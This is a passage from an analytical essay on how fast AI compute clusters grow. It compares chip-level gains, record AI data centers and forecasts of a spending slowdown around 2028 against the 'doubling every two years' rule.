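A die is a single piece of silicon. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can cover only a limited area at a time, and NVIDIA's largest dies had nearly reached that limit. For Blackwell, the company put two dies into one package and joined them with a very fast link, so that software can treat them as one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues count such a package as one GPU, and the table above uses the same convention.

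The trend is slower when measured per die. FP16 speed per die rose from 989 teraFLOP/s on the H100 to 1,250 on Blackwell and 2,000 on Rubin. Blackwell and Rubin each have two dies per package, so the 2.5x gain from the H100 to Blackwell came from doubling the number of dies and making each one 1.26x faster. From the A100 to Rubin, speed per die grew 6.4-fold, or 1.8x every two years, just below the two-year rule's range of two to three times.

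NVIDIA has changed its mind about whether to count dies or packages as GPUs. In 2025 Huang said that "Blackwell was named wrong" because each B200 contains two dies, Tom's Hardware reported. SemiAnalysis wrote that NVIDIA would count dies from Rubin onward, so the rack with 72 Rubin packages would be called the NVL144. The rack NVIDIA now sells is the NVL72, with 72 GPUs.

A forecaster who takes the GPU count from a 2025 announcement and the speed from a 2026 data sheet would get 144 × 4 = 576 petaFLOP/s for a rack whose actual speed is 288. Either way of counting GPUs gives the right total for a cluster, as long as the count and the speed per chip refer to the same unit.

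Keeping the number of chips constant can mean keeping either the number of GPUs or the number of dies constant. A company that replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs has the same number of GPUs but twice as many dies. Part of its performance gain comes from having more silicon, but the two-year rule counts all of the gain as an improvement in the chips.

### How much hardware AI clusters share with supercomputers

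Several examples support the third step. The five fastest supercomputers in June 2025 all used GPUs, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. NVIDIA advertises the fast links inside its Blackwell racks for both AI and HPC, and it sells smaller Blackwell and Rubin systems with four GPUs for scientific simulation as well as AI. LineShine, which has no GPUs, is an exception.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center that is part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. The basic unit is a pod of 72 Blackwell GPUs spread over two racks, with liquid cooling equipment for each rack. Two networks connect the parts of the cluster. Apart from the size, much of this would be familiar to someone who runs a modern GPU supercomputer.

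Supercomputers and AI clusters share hardware, so they also share its weaknesses. Prasanna estimates that GPU speed grew 48% a year but network capacity grew only 25% to 32%. The amount of data a GPU can exchange per operation therefore fell by 11% to 16% a year. Unless software makes up the difference, the sustained speed of both kinds of machine will grow more slowly than their peak speed.

Builders can spend money to avoid this. The 150-megawatt site gives each GPU 100 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the rest of the cluster, twice as much as in the reference design. Its designers measure the cluster by its speed on a single training run that uses every GPU. They assume that well-written software can overlap communication with computation and handle GPU failures, in which case performance grows with the number of GPUs.

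Shared hardware is a weaker reason to expect AI clusters to follow supercomputers. *Ride the Wave*, a paper by HPC researchers, argues that the center of advanced computing had already moved away from traditional HPC by 2023. If chip makers now design mainly for AI customers, the best AI hardware could improve quickly while supercomputers fall behind, and the falling FP64 speeds are consistent with this. Shared hardware supports a common limit on the speed of each chip, but not on the number of chips a buyer will install.

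### The constant number of chips

The fourth step therefore needs the added assumption that the number of chips stays constant, because only then does a cluster improve at the same rate as its chips.

Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading AI clusters grew 1.6x a year, as fast as performance per chip, so the two-year rule covers only about half of the growth they measured. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on training compute, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and that a site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs in 2026. With the planned number of chips, performance would grow about 150-fold in those four years, compared with about eightfold if the number had stayed at 24,000.

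The number of chips in supercomputers isn't constant either. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* describes HPC centers that get faster processors and keep adding more of them, at a rising cost. The two-year doubling in the first step therefore includes some growth in machine size, so its agreement with the GPU trend is partly a coincidence.

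The assumption is still reasonable for some purposes. It fits best for a public system, such as a university or national cluster, whose owner replaces it every five or six years in a building of a fixed size. A university that bought 1,000 A100s in 2020 and replaced them with 1,000 Rubin GPUs in 2026 would raise its FP16 peak from 0.31 to 4 exaFLOP/s, or 12.8x. Growth of two to three times every two years would give 8.7x to 31x over the same six and a quarter years. The assumption gives a fair estimate here, though all the growth comes when the new machine starts.

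A planner with a fixed budget does slightly worse, because new chips cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of NVIDIA's top GPUs rose 23% a year. Across all the GPUs they studied, FP16 speed per dollar grew about 2.0x every two years, and the Epoch AI figure they cite works out to 1.7x. On a fixed budget, one should therefore expect FP16 performance to grow at most about twofold every two years, the low end of the two-to-three-times range.

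A site with a fixed power supply has a similar problem. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. Replacing the 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 with the same number of Rubin GPUs would make it four times as fast in FP16, but it would need about 500 megawatts instead of 300. With 300 megawatts, it could power only 120,000 Rubin GPUs and would be about 2.4 times as fast.

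The two-year rule can also serve as a rough lower bound for companies that are still expanding. If a developer's next cluster has at least as many chips as its last one, cluster performance should grow at least as fast as performance per chip. However, Rubin's FP16 gain over Blackwell was only 1.6x, so about 1.7x every two years would be a safer lower bound than 2x.

A low estimate is cautious for some users but not for others. A university deciding how much computing it can promise its researchers should prefer a low number. For a government that wants to know how soon a rival could train a model of a given size, a low number is riskier than a high one, because the rival can buy more chips.

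## The case that AI clusters follow a faster trend of their own

AI companies have bought more chips for each new generation of clusters, so a forecaster can measure the growth of whole clusters instead of individual chips. Pilz and colleagues measured the leading AI clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and found growth of 2.5x a year. Epoch AI tracked the largest AI data center from August 2024 onward and found growth of 3.3x a year. Both rates are far above the roughly 1.4x a year that doubling every two years implies.

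### The leading clusters from 2019 to 2025

Nobody had published a comprehensive list of AI clusters, so Pilz and colleagues made one. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, then used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results, which came from more than 20,000 websites. They added GPU machines from the TOP500 and clusters from a database of notable AI models, and checked the candidates by hand. The final list has about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

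The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest, by peak FP16 performance, when they began operating. Pilz and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of speed against starting date, which assumes a constant yearly growth factor. They estimated that factor at 2.5x, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. Epoch AI illustrates the change with GPT-3, a 2020 model that took two weeks to train and that Colossus could train in under two hours.

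The same method gives a growth rate for each factor in the identities from the first section:

| What the builder supplied | Growth per year | What each unit delivered (FP16) | Growth per year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6x | Speed per chip | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| Dollars of hardware | 1.9x | Speed per dollar | 1.36x | 1.8x |
| Megawatts | 2.0x | Speed per watt | 1.34x | 1.8x |

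The last column shows how fast hardware improves for a fixed number of chips, budget or power supply. Speed per chip grows 1.5x to 1.7x a year (90% interval), or 2.2x to 2.9x every two years, which is within the range of the two-year rule. So the rule describes the leading AI clusters well if each new one has as many chips as the last.

Over five years, better chips alone would have made a leading cluster about 10 times as fast. Builders also used more chips, and the two changes together made it about 100 times as fast.

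The three rows are not independent evidence, because the power row partly repeats the chip row. Pilz and colleagues had reported power figures for only 15% of systems and estimated the rest from the type and number of chips. Their cost estimate for any single cluster could be wrong by a factor of three.

### Why AI clusters outgrew supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues compare their growth rate of 2.5x a year with 1.45x a year for the fastest machine on the TOP500. The 1.45x figure is about right for the years they studied.

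They suggest that the gap comes from specialized chips and faster growth in spending. AI work consists mostly of matrix operations that a chip can run in parallel, so designers could improve AI chips much faster than CPUs. Governments paid for most of the machines that shaped the TOP500, and their budgets rose slowly. Companies increased their spending much faster, because better clusters produced better AI systems, which brought in more users and investment. Summit cost about $200 million and Colossus about $7 billion.

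Money seems to be the more important reason. Speed per chip in the leading AI clusters grew 1.6x a year, so with a constant number of chips, their total speed would have grown only slightly faster than that of the No. 1 supercomputer.

Comparing private and public owners is a useful test because both can buy the same chips. The leading company clusters grew 2.7x a year, while the leading government and university clusters grew 1.9x. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Chip counts in company clusters grew 1.8x a year, and speed per chip grew 1.5x. Chip counts in public clusters grew only 1.1x to 1.2x a year, depending on the number format, and the intervals around those figures include no growth.

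Public clusters are therefore close to the case the two-year rule assumes, but their growth of 1.9x a year comes to 3.6x every two years, somewhat above the rule's range. The interval around that two-year rate is wide (2.6x to 4.8x), so the rule may still be right for a national laboratory or a university, but it is more likely too low than too high.

Public owners also had the biggest machines at first, but by March 2025 the US government's El Capitan had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, so the faster company trend now describes most of that performance.

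### How much the rate depends on which machines count

A regression on 57 clusters is not the same as the record of the single largest one. These are some of the leaders that Pilz and colleagues list:

| Date | Leading AI cluster | FP16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | 3.5 | 28,000 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 6.0 | 108,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 14.4 | 38,000 |
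| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24.3 | 25,000 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | 198 | 200,000 |

From Summit to Meta's cluster, the top speed grew 7-fold in five years, or 2.2x every two years. Meta's cluster even had slightly fewer chips than Summit. For those five years the leader kept to the two-year rule, and then Colossus raised the record 8-fold in nine months. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit a speed ten times too high, which would make Colossus look only about 6 times as fast. The correct ratio is 57.)

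The regression gives a much higher rate because it includes every cluster that entered the top ten. For both results to hold, the typical newcomer in 2019 must have been far slower than Summit, and later newcomers must have caught up. Part of the 2.5x therefore probably comes from companies catching up after starting well behind the national laboratories, which can happen only once. Colossus shows that companies kept advancing after they caught up, but it is only one machine.

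The list of leading clusters may also be wrong, because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster performance and less than 4% of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's newer data include a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, more than three times Meta's cluster. If a Google cluster of that size was already running in June 2024, the performance of the leading cluster had grown about 3.5x every two years since Summit, rather than 2.2x.

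The starting year matters too. Pilz and colleagues found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the trend line. They had chosen 2019 before collecting the data, so they did not pick it to get a high number. But Epoch AI acknowledges that including the older systems would probably lower the growth rate, especially in the first half of the period. Pilz and colleagues left them out because they were used by scientists rather than AI developers, which is fair if the question is about AI companies.

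The interval of 2.4x to 2.7x reflects only the scatter of the 57 points around the line. It doesn't allow for missing clusters or a different starting year, so the real uncertainty is larger. The choice of number format matters less. Using the fastest format each chip supports, from FP32 down to FP8, gives 2.6x a year instead of 2.5x, though more of that growth comes from better chips and less from additional ones.

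### Training runs and Google's machines

The largest training runs could hardly have grown as they did unless clusters had also grown quickly. The total computation used in the largest runs grew 4.2x a year between 2018 and 2024, according to a study that Pilz and colleagues cite, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models. Part of this increase came from longer runs, whose duration grew about 1.4x a year.

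Pilz and colleagues estimated the cluster performance each training run needed by dividing its total arithmetic by its duration and adjusting for chip utilization. The performance needed for the largest runs grew 3.4x a year, while the performance of the largest company clusters, measured in their fastest number format, grew 3.0x. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

This is good support for the faster trend, with two qualifications. The cluster dataset uses the database of AI models as one of its sources, so the two trends are not fully independent. Also, throughout the period the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training run needed, so developers could have trained larger models for a while by using more of their existing clusters.

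Google's machines are a better check because Pilz and colleagues mostly missed them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) covers five generations of TPUs over eight years. Google connects these chips in pods, which are groups that share a dedicated network.

| | TPU v2 | Ironwood | Growth in eight years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per pod | 256 | 9,216 | 36x | 1.6x |
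| 16-bit speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 46 | 2,307 | 50x | 1.6x |
| 16-bit peak per pod (exaFLOP/s) | 0.012 | 21.3 | 1,800x | 2.6x |

These are almost exactly the rates that Pilz and colleagues found, including the even split between more chips and better ones. The paper itself describes peak performance as growing nearly 100% a year, but the 3,600-fold gain it reports, which includes the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, works out to 2.8x a year, or growth of about 180%.

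However, the number of chips per pod has nearly stopped growing. It rose from 256 to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,960, and then only to 9,216 with Ironwood. Clusters can be larger than one pod, since Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several sites, but the latest gain in pod performance came almost entirely from better chips. Peak speed also overstates the improvement in newer pods, because memory bandwidth per chip rose only about 10x over the eight years, and the network's capacity to carry data between the two halves of a pod rose about 40x.

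The world's total stock of AI chips seems to be growing at a similar rate. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million AI chips, a number that should double roughly every nine months, or grow 2.5x a year. They probably mean H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI counts 20.2 million of those sold through 2025. If so, the 2.5x growth reflects both more chips and better ones.

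AI 2027's forecast from April 2025 is a little lower for the world and higher for the leading company. In it, the silicon in AI chips grows 1.65x a year and the performance of each unit of silicon grows 1.35x, so the world's total AI computing power grows about 2.25x. The leading company's computing power grows 3.4x a year because its share of the total also rises. A company's total is not the same as its largest cluster, but the forecast shows how one buyer can outgrow the whole industry for a time, though not indefinitely, because its share can't exceed 100%.

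### The record for the largest AI data center

The dataset of Pilz and colleagues ends in March 2025, just after the jump to Colossus. Ben Cottier's analysis of June 2026, part of Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collection, covers the period since. It starts in August 2024, when Colossus came online, and follows whichever site had the most computing capacity at each date, counted in H100-equivalents at FP8. These are the records up to the time of publication:

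| Date | Largest AI data center | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
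| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

A fitted line gives growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. Much of the difference between this rate and 2.5x comes from what each study measured. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at company clusters and used FP8, they found growth of 3.2x a year since mid-2021. The two datasets show nearly the same growth for company clusters, so the 3.3x figure is not proof that growth has sped up.

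Epoch AI reports only ten past observations, although its published table has the nine above, and they come from only five sites. The capacities are uncertain, as described earlier, and Epoch AI expects a date to be off by more than three months about 20% of the time. To test the effect, it ran 1,000 simulations that shifted the capacities and dates at random, picked out the record holders again and refitted the line. The growth rate was 2.3x a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1x at the 95th.

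That range is very wide, and Epoch AI calls it illustrative rather than a true confidence interval. But even the low end, 5.3x every two years, is well above the doubling predicted by the two-year rule, so errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the gap between the rule and the recent record.

The choice of period is a more serious objection. Epoch AI starts in August 2024 partly because its data probably miss some of the leading clusters before 2024, and partly because the AI investment boom began to deliver finished data centers then. The trend therefore shows how fast clusters grow during a boom, and less than two years of data can't show how long that pace will last.

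A longer period gives a slower rate. Summit led both the TOP500 in November 2018 and the list of AI clusters in 2019, so it is a natural starting point for both trends. Eight years later, the fastest supercomputer on Linpack was 15 times as fast as Summit. The largest AI data center, Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 3,500 for Summit. That is a 318-fold gain, or about 2.1x a year and 4.2x every two years. This figure is rough because it compares a machine with a site. But it measures only the growth of the leader, not catch-up by smaller clusters, and it is still above the top of the two-year rule's range.

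### A pause until late 2027

The 1.11 million figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's data for early November 2026, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). It is below the 1.4 million for 2026 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and about 17% below the 3.3x trend line, which had reached about 1.3 million by then.

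The gap will probably widen. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, because several other sites would reach only about a million H100-equivalents. The trend line would reach about 2.9 million by July 2027. If the record is still about 1.1 million then, it will have grown only about 3.7x in the two years since June 2025, not far above the two-year rule. However, iXBT reports that SpaceXAI plans to start more Blackwell clusters at Colossus 2 by mid-2027, so the record may grow more in that period than Epoch AI expected.

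Epoch AI then expects a return to the trend, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the QTS site in Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Both are still below the trend line, which reaches about 5.3 million by January 2028. Hyperion would be near the bottom of the range Epoch AI's regression predicts. If Hyperion opens on schedule, the record will have grown about 3x a year since August 2024.

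These dates are plans, and Epoch AI notes that delays are more likely than early openings. It also reviewed the known projects that could plausibly set a record and concluded that growth is unlikely to exceed the current trend through 2028. So 3.3x a year is better treated as an upper limit for the next two years than as a central estimate. Even the slower rate of 2.5x a year, if it continued until 2030, would require about 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts at one site. Whether a single site could get that much money and power is a separate question.

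### A data center is not always one cluster

The record is only a proxy for the size of the largest training cluster, because the buildings that Epoch AI counts as one AI data center "may or may not be networked together". Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a group of nearby buildings with a common owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart.

For example, Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, the coding-tool company Cursor and Anthropic. If they divide its 1.11 million H100-equivalents among themselves, none of them has a cluster that large, and the largest cluster in the world may be at a smaller site with only one user, such as Meta's Prometheus. Pilz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding systems that might not be single clusters.

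Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as the largest site by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 946 for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity because its chips do more work per watt.

A growth forecast depends less on the size of the gap between sites and clusters than on whether the gap is changing. If the largest cluster always filled about half of the largest site, both would grow at the same rate. But if companies increasingly share their largest sites or use them to run finished models, the record will overstate the growth of training clusters.

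The error could also go the other way. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing individual data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect sites in different regions. According to Epoch AI, developers had demonstrated clusters that span several sites by June 2026, but not at the largest scale. If these clusters become common, the largest cluster could keep growing through 2027 even if the largest site does not.

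## The case that growth will fall back to the hardware pace

The third view is that the fast growth of AI clusters is temporary, because spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. If hardware costs kept rising 1.9x a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the cost of the leading cluster would go from $7 billion in March 2025 to $1 trillion by late 2032. By 2038, it would equal the US economy's current annual output.

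Spending has to level off before that point. From then on, clusters can improve only about as fast as the hardware does. The two-year rule could therefore hold in the long run even if clusters are improving faster than that now.

### What remains when a resource stops growing

If the supply of money, power or chips stops growing, a cluster gains only from improvements in what each dollar, watt or chip delivers:

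| What stops growing | Data | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | AI chips, 2010–2023, FP32 | 1.39x | 2.1 years | 1.9x |
| Budget | Leading clusters, 2019–2025, FP16 | 1.36x | 2.3 years | 1.8x |
| Budget | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 2.2x |
| Power | AI chips, 2010–2023, FP32 | 1.26x | 3.0 years | 1.6x |
| Power | Leading clusters, 2019–2025, FP16 | 1.34x | 2.4 years | 1.8x |
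| Power | Leading AI chips, FP16 | 1.40x | 2.1 years | 2.0x |
| Number of chips | Leading clusters, 2019–2025, FP16 | 1.6x | 1.5 years | 2.6x |

The rows for leading clusters come from Pilz and colleagues, the FP32 rows from Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study, and the 1.40x figure from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). All seven results are near the two-year rule, but most are at or slightly below its lower end.

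The last row is higher because chips have become more expensive and use more power. If speed per chip grows 1.6x a year and speed per dollar 1.36x, the cost per chip grows by 1.6/1.36, or about 1.18x a year. A builder who keeps the number of chips constant therefore spends about five times as much after ten years. If money is the limit, growth settles at the per-dollar rate rather than the per-chip rate. If power is the tighter limit, growth settles at the per-watt rate.

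The per-dollar rate is also the least settled. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, divides the combined speed of all the chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Growth averaged 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The data cover only three years and one big change of chip generation, which is a short basis for a forecast.

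A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, which is 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also 1.49x a year over nine years. Counting only the roughly 130-fold gain in FP16 performance gives 1.42x a year, so about 1.4x is a reasonable central figure.

Spending is more likely to grow with the economy than to freeze. With 3% annual economic growth and a 1.39x annual gain from better hardware, performance would grow 1.43x a year, or 2.05x every two years, almost exactly the popular "doubling every two years".

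Any owner who keeps old chips running would also return to this pace gradually. Suppose a company's total computing power has just tripled in a year and its annual spending then stays flat, while each dollar buys 1.4x more computing power every year. If it retires nothing, its total grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. Performance growth between new clusters, each bought with one year's budget, would drop to 1.4x immediately.

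### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Early versions of this argument were about training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, which depends on the length of the run as well as the speed of the cluster. In 2018 OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 10x a year. For 1959 to 2012 it found a doubling time of about two years.

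OpenAI attributed the fast growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit this growth eventually but thought spending could still rise a lot, since the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI gave no end date, suggested that the trend could last several more years, and warned against being confident that it would stop soon.

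Weeks later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable. Growth did slow sharply. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated the cost of staying on the 3.4-month doubling trend. They measured training in petaFLOPS-days, the work done in a day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second. One petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on TPUs rented from Google. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million at full chip utilization. On the trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days, costing more than $450 million.

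The extrapolated cost of a single model then passed a series of landmarks:

| Landmark | Cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would barely delay the last date. It would move to November 2026 if performance per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chip supply gave a similar deadline. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year and that, by December 2025, one model would occupy every such chip for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, the deadline would move by only a year. They concluded that the trend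 would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

Extending the trend in training compute to the end of 2024 gives about 1.5 billion petaFLOPS-days for the largest model. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both trained that year, may have used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 3.5 million petaFLOPS-days, less than 1/400 of the extrapolated figure.

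But growth didn't fall anywhere near the hardware pace. Lohn and Musser had expected it to slow rather than stop, and it settled at about 5x a year, while training costs have risen 3.5x a year, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Some spending that looked extravagant in 2022 has also happened. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the cluster in Abilene, Texas, will cost $22 billion to $28 billion, although its owners can spread that over several models.

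Today's slower trends make the deadline harder to predict. If the budget turns out to be ten times larger than expected, the deadline moves back by only about one year when costs grow about tenfold a year, but by about three and a half years when they grow 1.9x a year.

### The 2022 model of a return to Moore's law

In 2022, the researchers who founded Epoch AI modeled when the fast trend would end. Their data came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute in those systems doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterward. The earlier rate is 1.8x to 2.7x every two years, which roughly matches the two-year rule.

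The model assumes that training compute doubles every six months at first and gradually returns to a doubling every 20 months or so. At the "reversion date" the two rates have equal weight. To choose that date, the researchers repeated Carey's calculation with the newer data, asking how long spending could keep rising under three assumptions about the cost of computing:

| Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Reversion date | Weight |
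|---|---|---|
| 12 years | about 2030 | 75% |
| 7 years | about 2034 | 20% |
| 4 years | about 2040 | 5% |

None of these dates has arrived, but the model's projection for 2025 can already be checked. It put the largest training run at about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. If the estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 is right, training compute has grown past the model's upper bound, and developers are using up the available money sooner than it projected.

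The cost assumption was too pessimistic. At 1.39x a year, the cost of computing falls tenfold in seven years, and at the newer 1.49x it takes less than six. Both rates are closer to the second scenario than to the first, which carried 75% of the weight. Under the model, cheaper computing should have moved the most likely reversion date from about 2030 toward 2034.

Growth also returns to the hardware pace much more slowly than the word "reversion" suggests. The median projection still grows about 3.6x a year between 2025 and 2030 and 1.9x a year in the 2040s, so the model does not support the two-year rule for the 2030s.

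### Who expects a slowdown now, and when

Most recent forecasts of a slowdown point to 2028 or a little later. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes the simplest case. The performance of frontier training systems grows 3.55x a year, and their cost grows 2.35x. At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls the first figure borderline plausible and rules out the second unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once funding stops rising, performance would grow only 1.4x a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one expected between 2022 and 2028, would then take until about 2050.

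OpenAI's spending forecasts also imply a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combined those forecasts, which run through 2030, with the assumption that performance per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's computing power then grew at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. Assuming that computing power, not research labor, limits AI progress, the paper estimated that AI systems able to complete month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

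Epoch AI gives a different reason to expect a slowdown: bigger projects take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

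This is a slowdown but not a return to the hardware pace. Growing from $15 billion of computing hardware, the essay's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, to $1 trillion in 2035 requires spending to rise 1.5x a year. With hardware gains, performance would still grow about 2.1x a year. So far the delay hasn't appeared in OpenAI's budget. The essay assumed that spending would grow 2.2x a year. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

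That newsletter also explains why the leading developers could keep growing quickly for a few years after the industry slows. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and they quadruple their computing power each year while the world triples its own, they reach about 80% within five years. After that they can't grow faster than the total. Continuing to quadruple would then require total spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of what the world now produces.

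Financial analysts have settled on 2028 too:

- Goldman Sachs expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to grow about 100% in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*.
- JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to be nearly flat by early 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% that year, as reported by 文 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*.
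- A Wells Fargo analyst quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* said most investors now agree that spending will slow "meaningfully" in 2028.

With a 1.49x gain in performance per dollar, Goldman's figures imply that the computing power bought would grow about 2.3x in 2027 and 1.7x in 2028. The 2028 figure is at the top of the two-year rule's range. If spending fell 10%, growth would be 1.3x, just below the range. These estimates assume that chips keep the same share of spending. They are also for the whole industry, so the largest cluster could grow faster if one company concentrates its chips at one site.

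### The reply that growth can continue

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. It says the most credible causes of an earlier break from the trend are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how companies develop AI, such as automating much of the research. This doesn't really contradict the newsletter, which is mostly about what happens once the leading developers have used up their room to grow.

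Growth in computing power has already slowed once without returning to the hardware pace. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A slowdown in 2028 could likewise leave growth well above the hardware pace of 1.4x a year.

Forecasts of spending have also been too low. AI companies raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). This is a good reason to distrust any precise date for a slowdown, but it is weaker evidence against a slowdown itself, since companies can also cut their plans.

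The argument from GDP assumes that the rest of the economy has to pay for AI. The strongest reply is that AI might make the economy grow much faster. If AI systems did enough useful work to raise growth from 3% to, say, 20% a year, the ceiling on AI spending would rise too, and the spending could pay for itself. Epoch AI treats this as the only way for 4x annual growth to last. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News, in *Data centers are unpopular*, that sustained spending at this level would require about $2 trillion in revenue for the major AI companies by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely.

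Growth in training compute could also slow while clusters keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that training runs, which have been getting longer, will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Without the 1.4x a year from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. Someone who saw only the training figures could mistake this for the start of a return to the hardware pace.

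The date of any slowdown matters a great deal to a forecast, because each additional year of growth at 2.5x instead of 1.41x makes clusters 1.8 times as large at every later date. If the fast trend lasts until the end of 2028, a forecast that assumes a two-year doubling from the end of 2026 will be too low by a factor of about 3 from then on. If the trend lasts until the end of 2030, the factor is almost 10.

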